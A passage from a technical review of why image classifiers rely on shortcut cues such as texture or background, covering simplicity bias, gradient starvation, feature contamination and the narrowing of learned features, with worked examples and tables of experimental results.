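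Geirhos and colleagues had also tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, where they did far worse than people. But, as with the sketches in PACS, it is unclear whether the lack of texture caused those errors. The mixed images were meant to avoid this problem, since they look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture cues.

The preference for texture seems to come largely from the training images. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that classifies an image using only small patches, ignoring how they fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five guesses included the correct class for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore classify many ImageNet images without recognising whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues found that training an ordinary ResNet-50 on stylised images, which have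 the texture of paintings, raised its share of choices based on shape from 22 to 81 per cent without any change to its design.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of contour, either of which may have prompted a "texture" answer. The style-transfer program also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered unsure participants towards shape.

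Burgert and colleagues' own test, which uses 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories, removes cues instead of setting them against each other. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 9 pieces to break up the overall shape and 36 to break up its parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy on the original photographs that each observer kept.

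| Observer | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

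The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when images had little texture, but only slightly more than a quarter when the parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts, and that better training can reduce this reliance considerably. Better training did not do so for EfficientNet.

The columns are hard to compare, however, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture in the images, while shuffling 36 pieces left about 18 per cent of the shape. A network that used both cues equally would therefore do worse on the shuffled images. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which might cause further errors. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations leave traces of each cue and introduce artefacts.

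The dispute is partly about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", even though each bottle has a contour. Burgert and colleagues would count such contours as shape. A network that recognises cats by the look of an eye or an ear could therefore appear texture-biased in the conflict test and reliant on local shape in the other test. Both sets of results are compatible with a basic ResNet-50 that relies more on small parts of an object than on its overall outline.

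A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, and the result depends on how strongly each appears in the mixed image. A removal test shows whether the network can still classify images without a particular cue. It may fail to reveal a cue that the network uses heavily if another cue is enough on its own.

Burgert and colleagues extended their test to other kinds of image by training a ResNet-50 on each of 15 datasets. On everyday photographs, accuracy fell most when they disrupted shape. On most of the medical datasets, colour mattered more, and on satellite and aerial images the networks depended more on texture than they did elsewhere. Since all the networks had the same design, the cues they rely on must depend a good deal on which cues are useful in the training set.

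### Two cues that both predict the label perfectly

Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because training may favour one of two equally reliable cues. The simplest example is a linear classifier with two features. Let the label $y$ be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A texture feature has the value $2y$ and an outline feature has the value $y$, so each image is

$$x = y\,(2,\,1)$$

and either feature is enough to classify every image correctly. The classifier computes the score $w \cdot x$ and answers "dog" if it is positive. Training starts from $w = (0,0)$ and uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the usual loss for two classes, $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, each step adds to $w$ a positive multiple of

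$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\,w\cdot x}}\; y\,x$$

The fraction is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong class. Since $y^2 = 1$, the vector $yx$ is $(2,1)$ for every image, dog or cat. All the steps point the same way, and after any amount of training the weights are $w = c\,(2,1)$ for some positive $c$. The score is then

$$w \cdot x = y\,(4c + c) = 5cy$$

with four fifths of it from texture. Now suppose that texture reverses at test time, so that dogs have the texture of cats and cats the texture of dogs. Each image becomes $y\,(-2, 1)$ and its score becomes $-3cy$, which has the wrong sign. The classifier gets every image wrong, although the outline feature still predicts every label perfectly.

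Texture gained a larger weight than outline only because its values were larger. Nothing in training favored outline, because texture never led to a mistake on a training image.

The two kinds of test would give very different results for this classifier. If a researcher sets the texture feature to zero, the score is $cy$ and every answer is right. Removing outline instead leaves $4cy$, again with no errors. The classifier needs only one of the two cues, but it follows texture whenever they conflict. A real ResNet-50 could likewise keep most of its accuracy on smoothed images and still follow texture on the mixed ones.

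In this example, the features contain all the information needed to classify the reversed images, so new weights would fix the errors. In a deep network, training also determines the features, so the network might never learn a good outline feature.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied a more extreme case, in which a network learns to use only one of two cues even though either alone would be enough to classify perfectly. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly used it to explain why large networks do well on new images from the training distribution, since a simple rule is less likely to fit accidents of the training set. "Simple" had no precise meaning, so Shah and colleagues defined it for artificial data. By their definition, a cue is simpler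 if a decision boundary using that cue alone needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible.

A cue can be a single number. If dogs have positive values and cats negative ones, one threshold at zero separates them. If cats are near zero and dogs lie on both sides, the classifier needs two thresholds, which makes the cue more complex. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with both kinds of cue and many irrelevant numbers, relies almost entirely on the simpler cue. The weights on the more complex cue barely change from their small random starting values.

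The reason appears in the first training step, when dogs and cats both push the one-cut cue's weight in the same useful direction. For the two-cut cue, dogs with positive values push the weight up and dogs with negative values push it down, so the pushes nearly cancel. The network can't use this cue until it develops separate units for the two sides. By then the one-cut cue already classifies the training examples well, and with the *hinge loss* used in the proof, an example stops affecting the weights once its score is far enough on the correct side.

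Shah and colleagues made each image by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a picture from CIFAR-10. In one class, every image had a zero above a car, and in the other, a one above a truck. Four common network designs, including ResNet-50, reached 100 per cent accuracy. Replacing the vehicle with one from a randomly chosen image left the networks' answers, and even the distribution of their scores, essentially unchanged, but replacing the digit reduced their performance to chance.

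A network trained only on the bottom halves of the images, which showed the vehicles, told cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues suggest that the same bias towards simple cues may contribute to overconfidence, because a network that ignores the complex cue stays confident when that cue contradicts its answer.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues are more reliable. In another experiment with artificial data, a classifier using only the simple cue could reach at most 95 per cent accuracy, while any one of many complex cues was enough to reach 100 per cent. Networks trained on all the cues scored about 95 per cent on new examples, and fell to 50 per cent when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. When trained on data without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached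 100 per cent.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the glued-image experiment with all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and its networks also relied mainly on the digits. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used such partly artificial images because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Cutting a real photograph of a dog in half does not separate the dog's texture from its shape.

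Medical imaging provides some evidence from real images. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-50s trained to detect prostate tumours in two kinds of image of the same tissue. One kind shows the tissue in ordinary colour, stained with the standard dyes. The other records how strongly the tissue absorbs infrared light at ten wavelengths, and so contains more chemical information. The infrared networks were nevertheless less accurate on new patients, at 76.4 per cent compared with 83.9 per cent for the networks trained on stained tissue.

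The infrared images did contain enough information for the task. Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into imitation stained images, and a classifier trained on these reached 83.2 per cent. They then replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, which removes all spatial detail, and retrained. Accuracy on new patients fell by less than half a point, whereas averaging the stained images in the same way lowered it by more than 20 points. So the networks trained on full infrared images had gained almost nothing useful from tissue structure. Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since the average spectrum is an easy cue that already gives fairly good accuracy. That explanation fits the results, but they can't measure how simple each cue is the way Shah and colleagues could with artificial data.

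### Gradient starvation

A related account describes how a network learns other cues once it has learned one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later developed the idea into a general theory.

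In the two-feature example, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the classifier gives the wrong class. That probability is 0.5 before training and about 0.007 once the score reaches 5, when the image has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence. The loss is the same whether texture or outline produced the score, so any cue the network has not learned by then will get very little further training from that image.

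A stronger texture feature therefore leaves less for outline to contribute. Let texture have the value $sy$ instead of $2y$, and suppose that training stops when the score on the correct side is 5. The weights are $c\,(s, 1)$, so $c\,(s^2 + 1) = 5$, and the outline feature supplies

$$c = \frac{5}{s^2+1}$$

The trained network's response to the outline feature is 2.5 if outline and texture are equally strong, 1 if texture is twice as strong, and 0.5 if texture is three times as strong. The outline feature itself is the same in all three cases. Pezeshki and colleagues define gradient starvation this way, with one feature starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

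The proof of this effect relies on three simplifying assumptions. The network is so wide that its weights hardly change during training, which makes its output almost a linear function of those weights. There are only two classes, and the proof considers the interaction between two features. A "feature" in the proof is a mathematical direction in the network's response to the training set, so it may not correspond to a recognisable property such as fur or outline.

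Starvation can be harmless or even useful if the strong cue also works on the test images, because ignoring the weak cues may protect the network from overfitting. In the chess example, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that learning the arrows is a problem only because nothing in training then pushes the network to learn chess.

To test the theory, the researchers replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps scores from growing so high that images lose their influence on training. On Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in training but is mostly wrong at test time, this raised accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent. The new network had still learned colour, since it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network, on images with a reversed colour and no digit. But evidence from a digit's shape could now outweigh colour. This supports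 the idea that ordinary training had left shape underused, although the researchers chose their settings with access to the test domain.

They also used real photographs of celebrities from the CelebA collection, in which blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified hair colour correctly in 94.6 per cent of all test images, but in only 40.4 per cent of those showing blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy. With the penalty on outputs, the figures were 91.6 and 83.2 per cent. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used separate penalty settings for blond and dark hair, which may also have changed how much the rarer hair colour counted in training.

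### Why an unreliable cue gets weight when a reliable one is enough

Most of these examples give the shortcut an advantage, such as larger values, a simpler boundary or better accuracy in training. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether ERM would still use a shortcut without these advantages. They studied tasks in which a linear classifier can label every image correctly from the reliable cue alone. The shortcut has two values, matches the label in most but not all training images, and is independent of the reliable cue among images with the same label.

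In the smallest such task, shape always equals the label $y$, while background equals $y$ in 90 per cent of the training images and $-y$ in the rest. The *max-margin* classifier has the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This requires $w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{back}} \ge 1$ for images whose background matches the label, and $w_{\text{shape}} - w_{\text{back}} \ge 1$ for the others. Adding the two inequalities gives $w_{\text{shape}} \ge 1$, so the smallest solution is 1 for shape and 0 for background. This classifier ignores the background shortcut, even though the shortcut gives the right label for 90 per cent of the training images.

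However, Nagarajan and colleagues found that max-margin classifiers do use the shortcut on less artificial data. They traced this to two imbalances in the training set, which they call skews.

The *geometric skew* arises because classifying many images by a reliable cue takes larger weights than classifying a few. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They haven't proved why it happens, but suspect that a larger set contains more unusual examples. Suppose that classifying all the images by shape requires weights with a total size of 10, while the minority with the "wrong" background can be classified by shape with weights of size 2. A background weight of 1 gives the majority the required score of 1. It also gives the minority a score of −1, so shape has to supply 2 for them, which takes shape weights of size 4. The combined weights have a size of $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2}$,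 or about 4.1, which is much smaller than the 10 needed for shape alone. This works as long as the shape weights don't push any majority images towards the wrong class.

Their theorem makes this precise. Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background feature is 1 or −1, the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{back}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

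When the minority is nearly as hard to classify as the whole set, $r$ is close to 1 and the background weight is close to 0. When the minority is very small, $r$ is small. With $r = 0.04$, the background weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the background lowers the score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any image that scored only 1 in training.

The *statistical skew* affects training that stops after a limited time, as all real training does. In the task with one shape value and one background value, gradient descent would eventually reach the max-margin solution and ignore the background. At the start, though, all the images have equal influence, and the push on the background weight is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, compared with 1 for shape. The background weight therefore grows early on. Under an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one, it grows until the few images with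 the wrong background have as much influence as the many with the right one. That balance occurs at

$$w_{\text{back}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.1$$

From then on, the background becomes less important only because the shape weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time, since each image has less influence as its score rises. Training until the background weight is a tenth of the shape weight takes several thousand times as long as training until it is half. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a stronger link between background and label makes the shortcut fade more slowly.

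One experiment tested whether statistical skew affects deep networks by adding a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images. In the control set, every image appeared once with a line in its class's colour and once without this match. The other set contained the same images, but with the matching copies duplicated until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates change how often gradient descent sees an example but not which weights can separate the classes, so the comparison isolates statistical skew. A ResNet trained on the unbalanced set was more vulnerable to changes in the line than one trained on the control set. Because the line was an artificial shortcut added to real photographs, the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in deep networks, but not how much it contributes to errors on, say, images from a new camera trap.

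Nagarajan and colleagues also show that classifiers don't rely on the shortcut in the linear tasks they define if neither skew is present. They expect failures in realistic tasks to have other causes too, and conclude that no single mechanism explains all failures.

### Features that have nothing to do with the label

Shortcuts predict the label in training, but features that don't predict it can also harm a network. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this *feature contamination*. They prove, for two-layer networks in a simplified model of image data, that training can mix irrelevant features into the units that detect relevant ones. This happens because the units are nonlinear, and linear networks don't have the problem.

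Suppose each image has a shape value $y$ and a background brightness $b$ that averages 1 for both dogs and cats. In a linear classifier, dog images raise the brightness weight and cat images lower it by the same amount on average, so it stays near zero. In a network with *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, and an image affects a unit's weights only when the output is positive. A unit that detects dogs is mostly active on dogs, so dog images raise its brightness weight and few cat images lower it. The brightness weight of a unit that detects cats rises for the same reason.

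Suppose the dog unit ends up with weights of 1 on shape and 0.5 on brightness, and the cat unit with −1 and 0.5. The score is the dog unit's output minus the cat unit's. At the usual brightness of 1, dogs score $1.5 - 0 = 1.5$ and cats score $0 - 1.5 = -1.5$, so every answer is right. If the test images are much darker, with $b = -3$, the weighted sums in both units are negative for both dogs and cats. Both units then output zero, so every score is zero and the network can't distinguish the classes, even though brightness never predicted the label and shape is unchanged.

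Methods that search for shortcuts by looking for correlations with the label would miss features learned through feature contamination, such as $b$. Zhang and colleagues also found that the problem may persist even with a better training signal than labels. Networks they trained to reproduce the features of a pretrained network that transfers well still generalised poorly to new distributions. Those tests used real images and are consistent with feature contamination, but the proof of the mechanism covers only the simplified model.

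Nagarajan and colleagues reported a similar-looking failure on photographs of cats and dogs. They tinted most training images blue and a few green, independently of the label. When all the test images were tinted green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points or more. They argue instead that the tinting created a hidden correlation between the label and a certain combination of the colour channels. A drop caused by an apparently irrelevant change is therefore not enough to establish feature contamination.

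### How the preferred cue changes with the amount of data

In the accounts so far, it is mostly the properties of the cues and the training procedure that determine which cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that it also depends on the number of training images. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, a rule for predicting labels from images and the corrections needed where the rule is uncertain or wrong. For $N$ images, the expected length is

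$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$ and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label for the corrections. A simple cue has a small $L$, and a cue that predicts the label well has a small $D$.

The following invented figures compare three rules for recognising an animal. The third rule uses both shape and marks, such as a watermark, that show which collection an image came from. These marks help predict the animal because the collections contain different proportions of each animal.

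| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits per label | Total, 1,000 images | Total, 10,000 images | Total, 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 100 | 0.50 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Shape | 1,100 | 0.10 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 101,100 |
| Shape and collection marks | 10,100 | 0.05 | 10,150 | 10,600 | 60,100 |

Background colour gives the shortest description up to 2,500 images, and shape does from there to 180,000. Beyond that, the collection marks improve accuracy enough to outweigh their added complexity. More data therefore makes the classifier more robust at first, as it switches from background colour to shape, and then less robust, as it switches to the collection marks. This could matter for large image collections, since Liu and He showed that networks can learn to identify the collection an image came from.

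Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST with an added watermark. They controlled how well digit shape, colour and watermark each predicted the label, and how many watermark patterns there were. To estimate $L$ for a cue, they trained networks on sets in which only that cue predicted the label and measured how much excess loss built up before the network learned it. By this measure, a cue is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. They then trained new networks on all the cues together and recorded the number of images at which the preferred cue changed.

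The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976 across the settings. But the networks shifted gradually from one cue to the next, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Some of the agreement is expected, because $L$ is estimated by training the same kind of network. The result shows that learning curves for separate cues can predict which cue a network will rely on when all of them are available, but it doesn't explain why some cues take fewer examples to learn.

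The theory also implies that more data will not always help. If two cues predict the training labels perfectly, $D$ is zero for both, and the simpler one gives the shorter description at every $N$. A million more images with zeros above cars and ones above trucks would not shift a network from using the digits to using the vehicles. For that, the extra images have to include some on which the shortcut fails, such as a zero above a truck.

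Marty and colleagues' theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of cues, but they note that real tasks usually involve several partly predictive cues that interact. Applying their method to photographs would require some images in which fur, for example, predicts the class and outline doesn't, and others in which the reverse holds. Researchers can approximate such images by style transfer or shuffling, but the dispute between Geirhos and Burgert shows how easily these alterations can affect the result.

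## The case that the learned features are too narrow

A network trained on photographs may misclassify a pencil drawing because none of its features separates drawn dogs from drawn cats. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) argue that ordinary training makes such gaps likely. Training tends to keep a feature only if it lowers the loss on the training images. If texture already identifies the dogs, an outline feature doesn't lower the loss further, so the network may never learn it or may lose it during training, even if a new distribution requires it.

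### What one representation contains and another lacks

Zhang and Bottou judge a representation $\Phi$ by the best linear head that could be put on it. Its cost under the training distribution $P$ is

$$C^*_P(\Phi) = \min_w\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x),\, y)]$$

Adding features never raises this cost, because the head can give them zero weight. A representation $\Phi_1$ *contains information* that $\Phi_2$ lacks if adding it lowers the cost, so that $C^*_P(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2) < C^*_P(\Phi_2)$. Two representations carry *equivalent information* if combining them is no better than using either alone. "Information" here means only what a weighted sum of features can use. (The raw pixels contain everything an image can tell about its label, but a linear head can do little with them.)

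Suppose training always found a representation with the lowest possible loss under $P$. A second run with another random seed would reach the same loss, perhaps with different features. Combining the two representations can't raise the loss, which is already at its minimum, so they carry equivalent information.

This holds only for $P$, because the losses are averages over $P$. Suppose one representation is a texture feature $t$, another is an outline feature $o$, and the label $y$ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. In the photographs, $t = o = y$. With the squared loss $(w\cdot\Phi(x) - y)^2$, a weight of 1 gives either representation a loss of zero, so they are equivalent. In the drawings, $o$ still equals $y$, but $t$ is 1 or −1 at random. The best head for texture then has a weight of zero and a loss of 1, while outline still has a loss of zero. Outline therefore contains information that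 texture lacks in the drawings, and no test on photographs could have revealed this.

### How training can remove a redundant feature

In the earlier linear classifier example, gradient descent put most of the weight on texture and some on outline. A deeper network can lose the outline feature altogether. One possible cause is *weight decay*, a standard addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights.

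In a simplified network with a separate hidden unit for each cue, a unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$ adds $ab$ times the value of its cue to the score. For a given product $ab$, the sum of squared weights $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are equal in size, and it then equals $2|ab|$. If texture has the value $2y$ and outline the value $y$, the network can reach a score of 1 on the correct side using either cue or both. Texture alone needs a product of one half, which gives a sum of 1. Outline alone needs a product of 1, which gives a sum of 2, and any mixture of the two gives a larger sum than texture alone. The network with the smallest sum therefore sets both weights of the outline unit to zero, which removes outline from the representation.

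Units in real networks don't divide the cues so neatly, but some evidence points to a similar narrowing. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the effective rank of weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. The effective rank generally fell during training in networks for images, speech and text, and fell further with more weight decay.

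Zhang and Bottou tested the effect of weight decay on transfer. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze its features and fitted a linear probe to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset of small images. They then repeated the test with the datasets swapped. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Trained on | Weight decay | Accuracy on the same collection | Probe on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
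| CIFAR-10 | No | 91.41 | 49.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 94.89 | 29.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 70.37 | 78.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 76.78 | 75.92 |

Weight decay improved accuracy on the original task but harmed transfer in both directions. The harm was much greater for the network trained on ten classes, perhaps because separating ten classes requires fewer distinctions than separating a hundred.

### Combining networks that differ only in their random seed

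If single training runs leave out useful features, different runs may leave out different ones. Zhang and Bottou trained up to ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same images and settings, changing only the random seed. They then concatenated the networks' final features and fitted linear probes to the result. For comparison, they trained a wider ResNet-50 and a single network made of four ResNet-50s side by side with a shared head.

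| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist probe | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained jointly | 94 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 |

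Using ten networks instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 11.7 on iNaturalist. Part of the difference is because accuracy on iNaturalist started lower. But the ten networks also removed a larger share of the errors on the new tasks, about 19 per cent on iNaturalist and 24 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 11 per cent on ImageNet.

A longer representation also gives the probe more features, which could explain the gain regardless of what separate runs learn. The comparisons with four networks control for this, since the wide network and both sets of four supply the same number of features. On iNaturalist, training four networks jointly added about 4 points over a single ResNet-50, and training them separately added nearly 5 points more than that. The wide network added less than 1 point over the single ResNet-50, despite having four times as many parameters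 as either set.

The jointly trained networks also show how redundancy gets lost. When Zhang and Bottou fitted a linear classifier to each of the four parts, one part classified 74 per cent of the ImageNet training images correctly, and the other three classified 9, 1 and 0.4 per cent correctly. This fits gradient starvation, in which an image that one part already classifies well has little influence on what the other parts learn.

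Useful features can also appear during training and then vanish. In another experiment, Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 with an unusually high learning rate and saved it at five points. They combined the features from all five saved states and used them to classify new kinds of objects from one or five examples each. The combined features did much better than those of the best single state and about as well as five separately trained networks. The network had therefore learned features during training that its final state no longer contained, at least in a form that a simple classifier could use.

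Fine-tuning removes features in a similar way. On iNaturalist, one pretrained ResNet-50 reached 64.2 per cent accuracy after all its layers were fine-tuned, and ten joined networks fine-tuned together reached only 64.4. Fine-tuning the ten networks separately and then fitting a head to their joined features raised accuracy to 69.1 per cent. That is 5 points better than one network, compared with a 12-point advantage for probes on frozen features. A network with enough labelled images from the new task can learn some of what pretraining left out.

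These results show that separately trained networks differ in ways that matter on new tasks, but not that they rely on different cues, such as texture in one and outline in another. Ten networks might all detect outlines accurately on ImageNet but make independent errors on other images. Combining them would average out those errors and lower the loss on the new images. The definition would count this improvement as new information, even though combining the networks would not supply a cue that they all lack.

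### One large network or several small ones

A developer can use the same resources to train one large network or several smaller ones. The large network has enough capacity to learn every feature the small ones learn, so if the small ones still transfer better, the large network's narrower features are more likely due to training than to a lack of capacity.

Zhang and Bottou also found this in networks pretrained without labels. They combined four networks, with 2.3 billion parameters in total, that other researchers had pretrained on a billion Instagram images. After each network was fine-tuned separately on ImageNet, the combination reached 85.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.8 per cent for a single network of 10 billion parameters from the same family. Both were tested on ImageNet itself, so the comparison measures efficient use of parameters more than transfer to unfamiliar images.

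Yunis reports the same advantage in OOD linear probes, where networks that differed only in their seeds performed much better together than one model with more parameters. Penalising the networks for representing the similarities between images in the same way increased the advantage substantially. Changing the seed is thus a convenient way to get varied features, but it doesn't produce all the features that networks can learn from the training images.

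Changing the seed can't help if every run settles on the same simple cue. Shah and colleagues made images by gluing a digit above a vehicle. Ordinary networks used only the digit, whatever their seed, and combining the networks didn't change this. Yunis trained a small network on these images, identified the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, then trained a new network that could not use them, and repeated the process. Later networks began to use the vehicle. Each network still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but error on new images rose as the networks began to use the vehicle, which was the harder cue.

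The method did not help with larger image classifiers, where combining networks trained this way worked no better than combining networks trained with different seeds. Natural photographs may contain enough competing cues for different seeds alone to produce variety. Or the strongest directions in a large network may not correspond to single cues, so blocking them doesn't force the next network to learn a new one.

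### New classes and unfamiliar images of old classes

Most of these experiments change the classes as well as the images. A probe on iNaturalist learns from labelled examples to separate species that ImageNet may not distinguish, whereas a classifier tested on pencil drawings still has to tell dogs from cats, usually without any labelled drawings.

The two tasks can require different features. A network trained to recognise "bear" can represent all bears alike without doing worse on that task. Its features would then be useless for a later task that separates brown bears from black bears, but the network could still recognise a drawn bear or a polar bear, provided that it represents them like the other bears.

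Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) observed such a split in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used a scale factor to control how much training changed the features. At low settings, the hidden layers stayed close to their random starting values, while at high settings training thoroughly reshaped them to suit the ten classes.

Accuracy rose with the setting both on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10C, which has images of the same classes damaged by blur, noise and other corruptions. Probe accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 also rose at first but fell sharply at the highest settings. In the VGG-11 networks, images of each new class had spread out more around their centre in the representation, which made the classes harder to separate. In ResNet-18, the images of each class varied in more directions instead.

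Very strong feature learning can therefore harm the recognition of new classes without harming the recognition of old classes in damaged images. This most directly weakens the evidence from the weight-decay experiment, which also tests on new classes by moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The large drop there may be weak evidence of how weight decay affects performance on sketches or images from new cameras. But damaged photographs are only a partial substitute for either, because they keep much of the original colour and texture. A drawing may remove the cues that a network's narrowed features depend on.

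For held-out subtypes, the evidence is mixed. In BREEDS, retraining the last layer brought accuracy on the new subtypes to within 6 to 12 points of accuracy on the old ones. Missing features could explain the remaining gap, but it is much smaller than the original drop. Results from the pretrained networks of Su and colleagues suggest that features that separate the subtypes within a class, and so improve accuracy on a species probe, may do little to connect a new subtype to its class.

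Under this definition, the argument can apply to familiar classes as well as new ones. In the example with drawings, the classes stay the same and outline is redundant only in the photographs. Measuring how often this happens requires tests that change the images but keep the same classes.

### Camelyon17 and the Bonsai algorithm

Camelyon17, which contains tumour slides from different hospitals, is such a test. Zhang and Bottou trained DenseNet-121s that differed only in their random seeds and combined their representations, using labels only from the training hospitals. They also used *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of several others. The table shows accuracy at the test hospital for ordinary training, with settings chosen using data from the training hospitals. It also includes their result for the Bonsai algorithm.

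| Starting representation | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One ERM network | 66.6 | 9.8 |
| Two seeds, joined | 74.3 | 8.0 |
| Five seeds, joined | 75.0 | 2.7 |
| Twenty seeds, joined | 76.5 | 0.5 |
| Twenty seeds, distilled into one network | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Bonsai, two rounds | 78.2 | 2.6 |

Joining twenty networks raised accuracy by about 10 points and nearly eliminated the variation between runs. Averaging would also reduce the variation, so this test can't distinguish new cues from averaged errors either. But it shows that combining networks also helps with familiar classes in unfamiliar images.

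Bonsai produces variety deliberately. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, designed it to supply a broad set of features to methods such as IRM. The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the *discovery* phase, ordinary training produces a first network, whose answers divide the training images into a correctly classified group and a misclassified group. A new network then starts from random weights and minimises its loss on whichever group is worse. Its answers create two further groups for the next round.
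2. In the *synthesis* phase, a single network learns by distillation to reproduce the answers of all the earlier networks, with a separate linear head for each. Its features then serve as the starting point for other training methods.

Colored MNIST shows why the second round finds a new feature. Colour matches the label in 85 per cent of the pooled training images, and shape in 75 per cent. If the first network relies on colour, it correctly classifies the images whose colour matches the label and misclassifies the rest. When the images are split into these two groups, a colour rule is right for every image in the first and wrong for every image in the second. A shape rule is right for 75 per cent of each group, so its loss on its worse group is much lower.

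Zhang and colleagues trained six OOD methods on frozen Bonsai features from this dataset. Accuracy with the reversed colours ranged from 68.4 to 70.4 per cent, close to the 72.1 per cent scored by a network trained on images without colour. Starting from random weights, the same methods scored between 43.9 and 54.0 per cent. With ordinary pretraining, some came close to the Bonsai results, but the right length of pretraining was hard to guess, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. The researchers chose all these settings by accuracy on the test images, so the scores are optimistic.

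An ERM head on the same frozen features scored only 35.6 per cent. The features included shape, but colour was still the better predictor in training, so ERM gave colour too much weight. When a shortcut reverses, rich features therefore have to be combined with something that favours the reliable cue, such as IRM's comparison between training domains.

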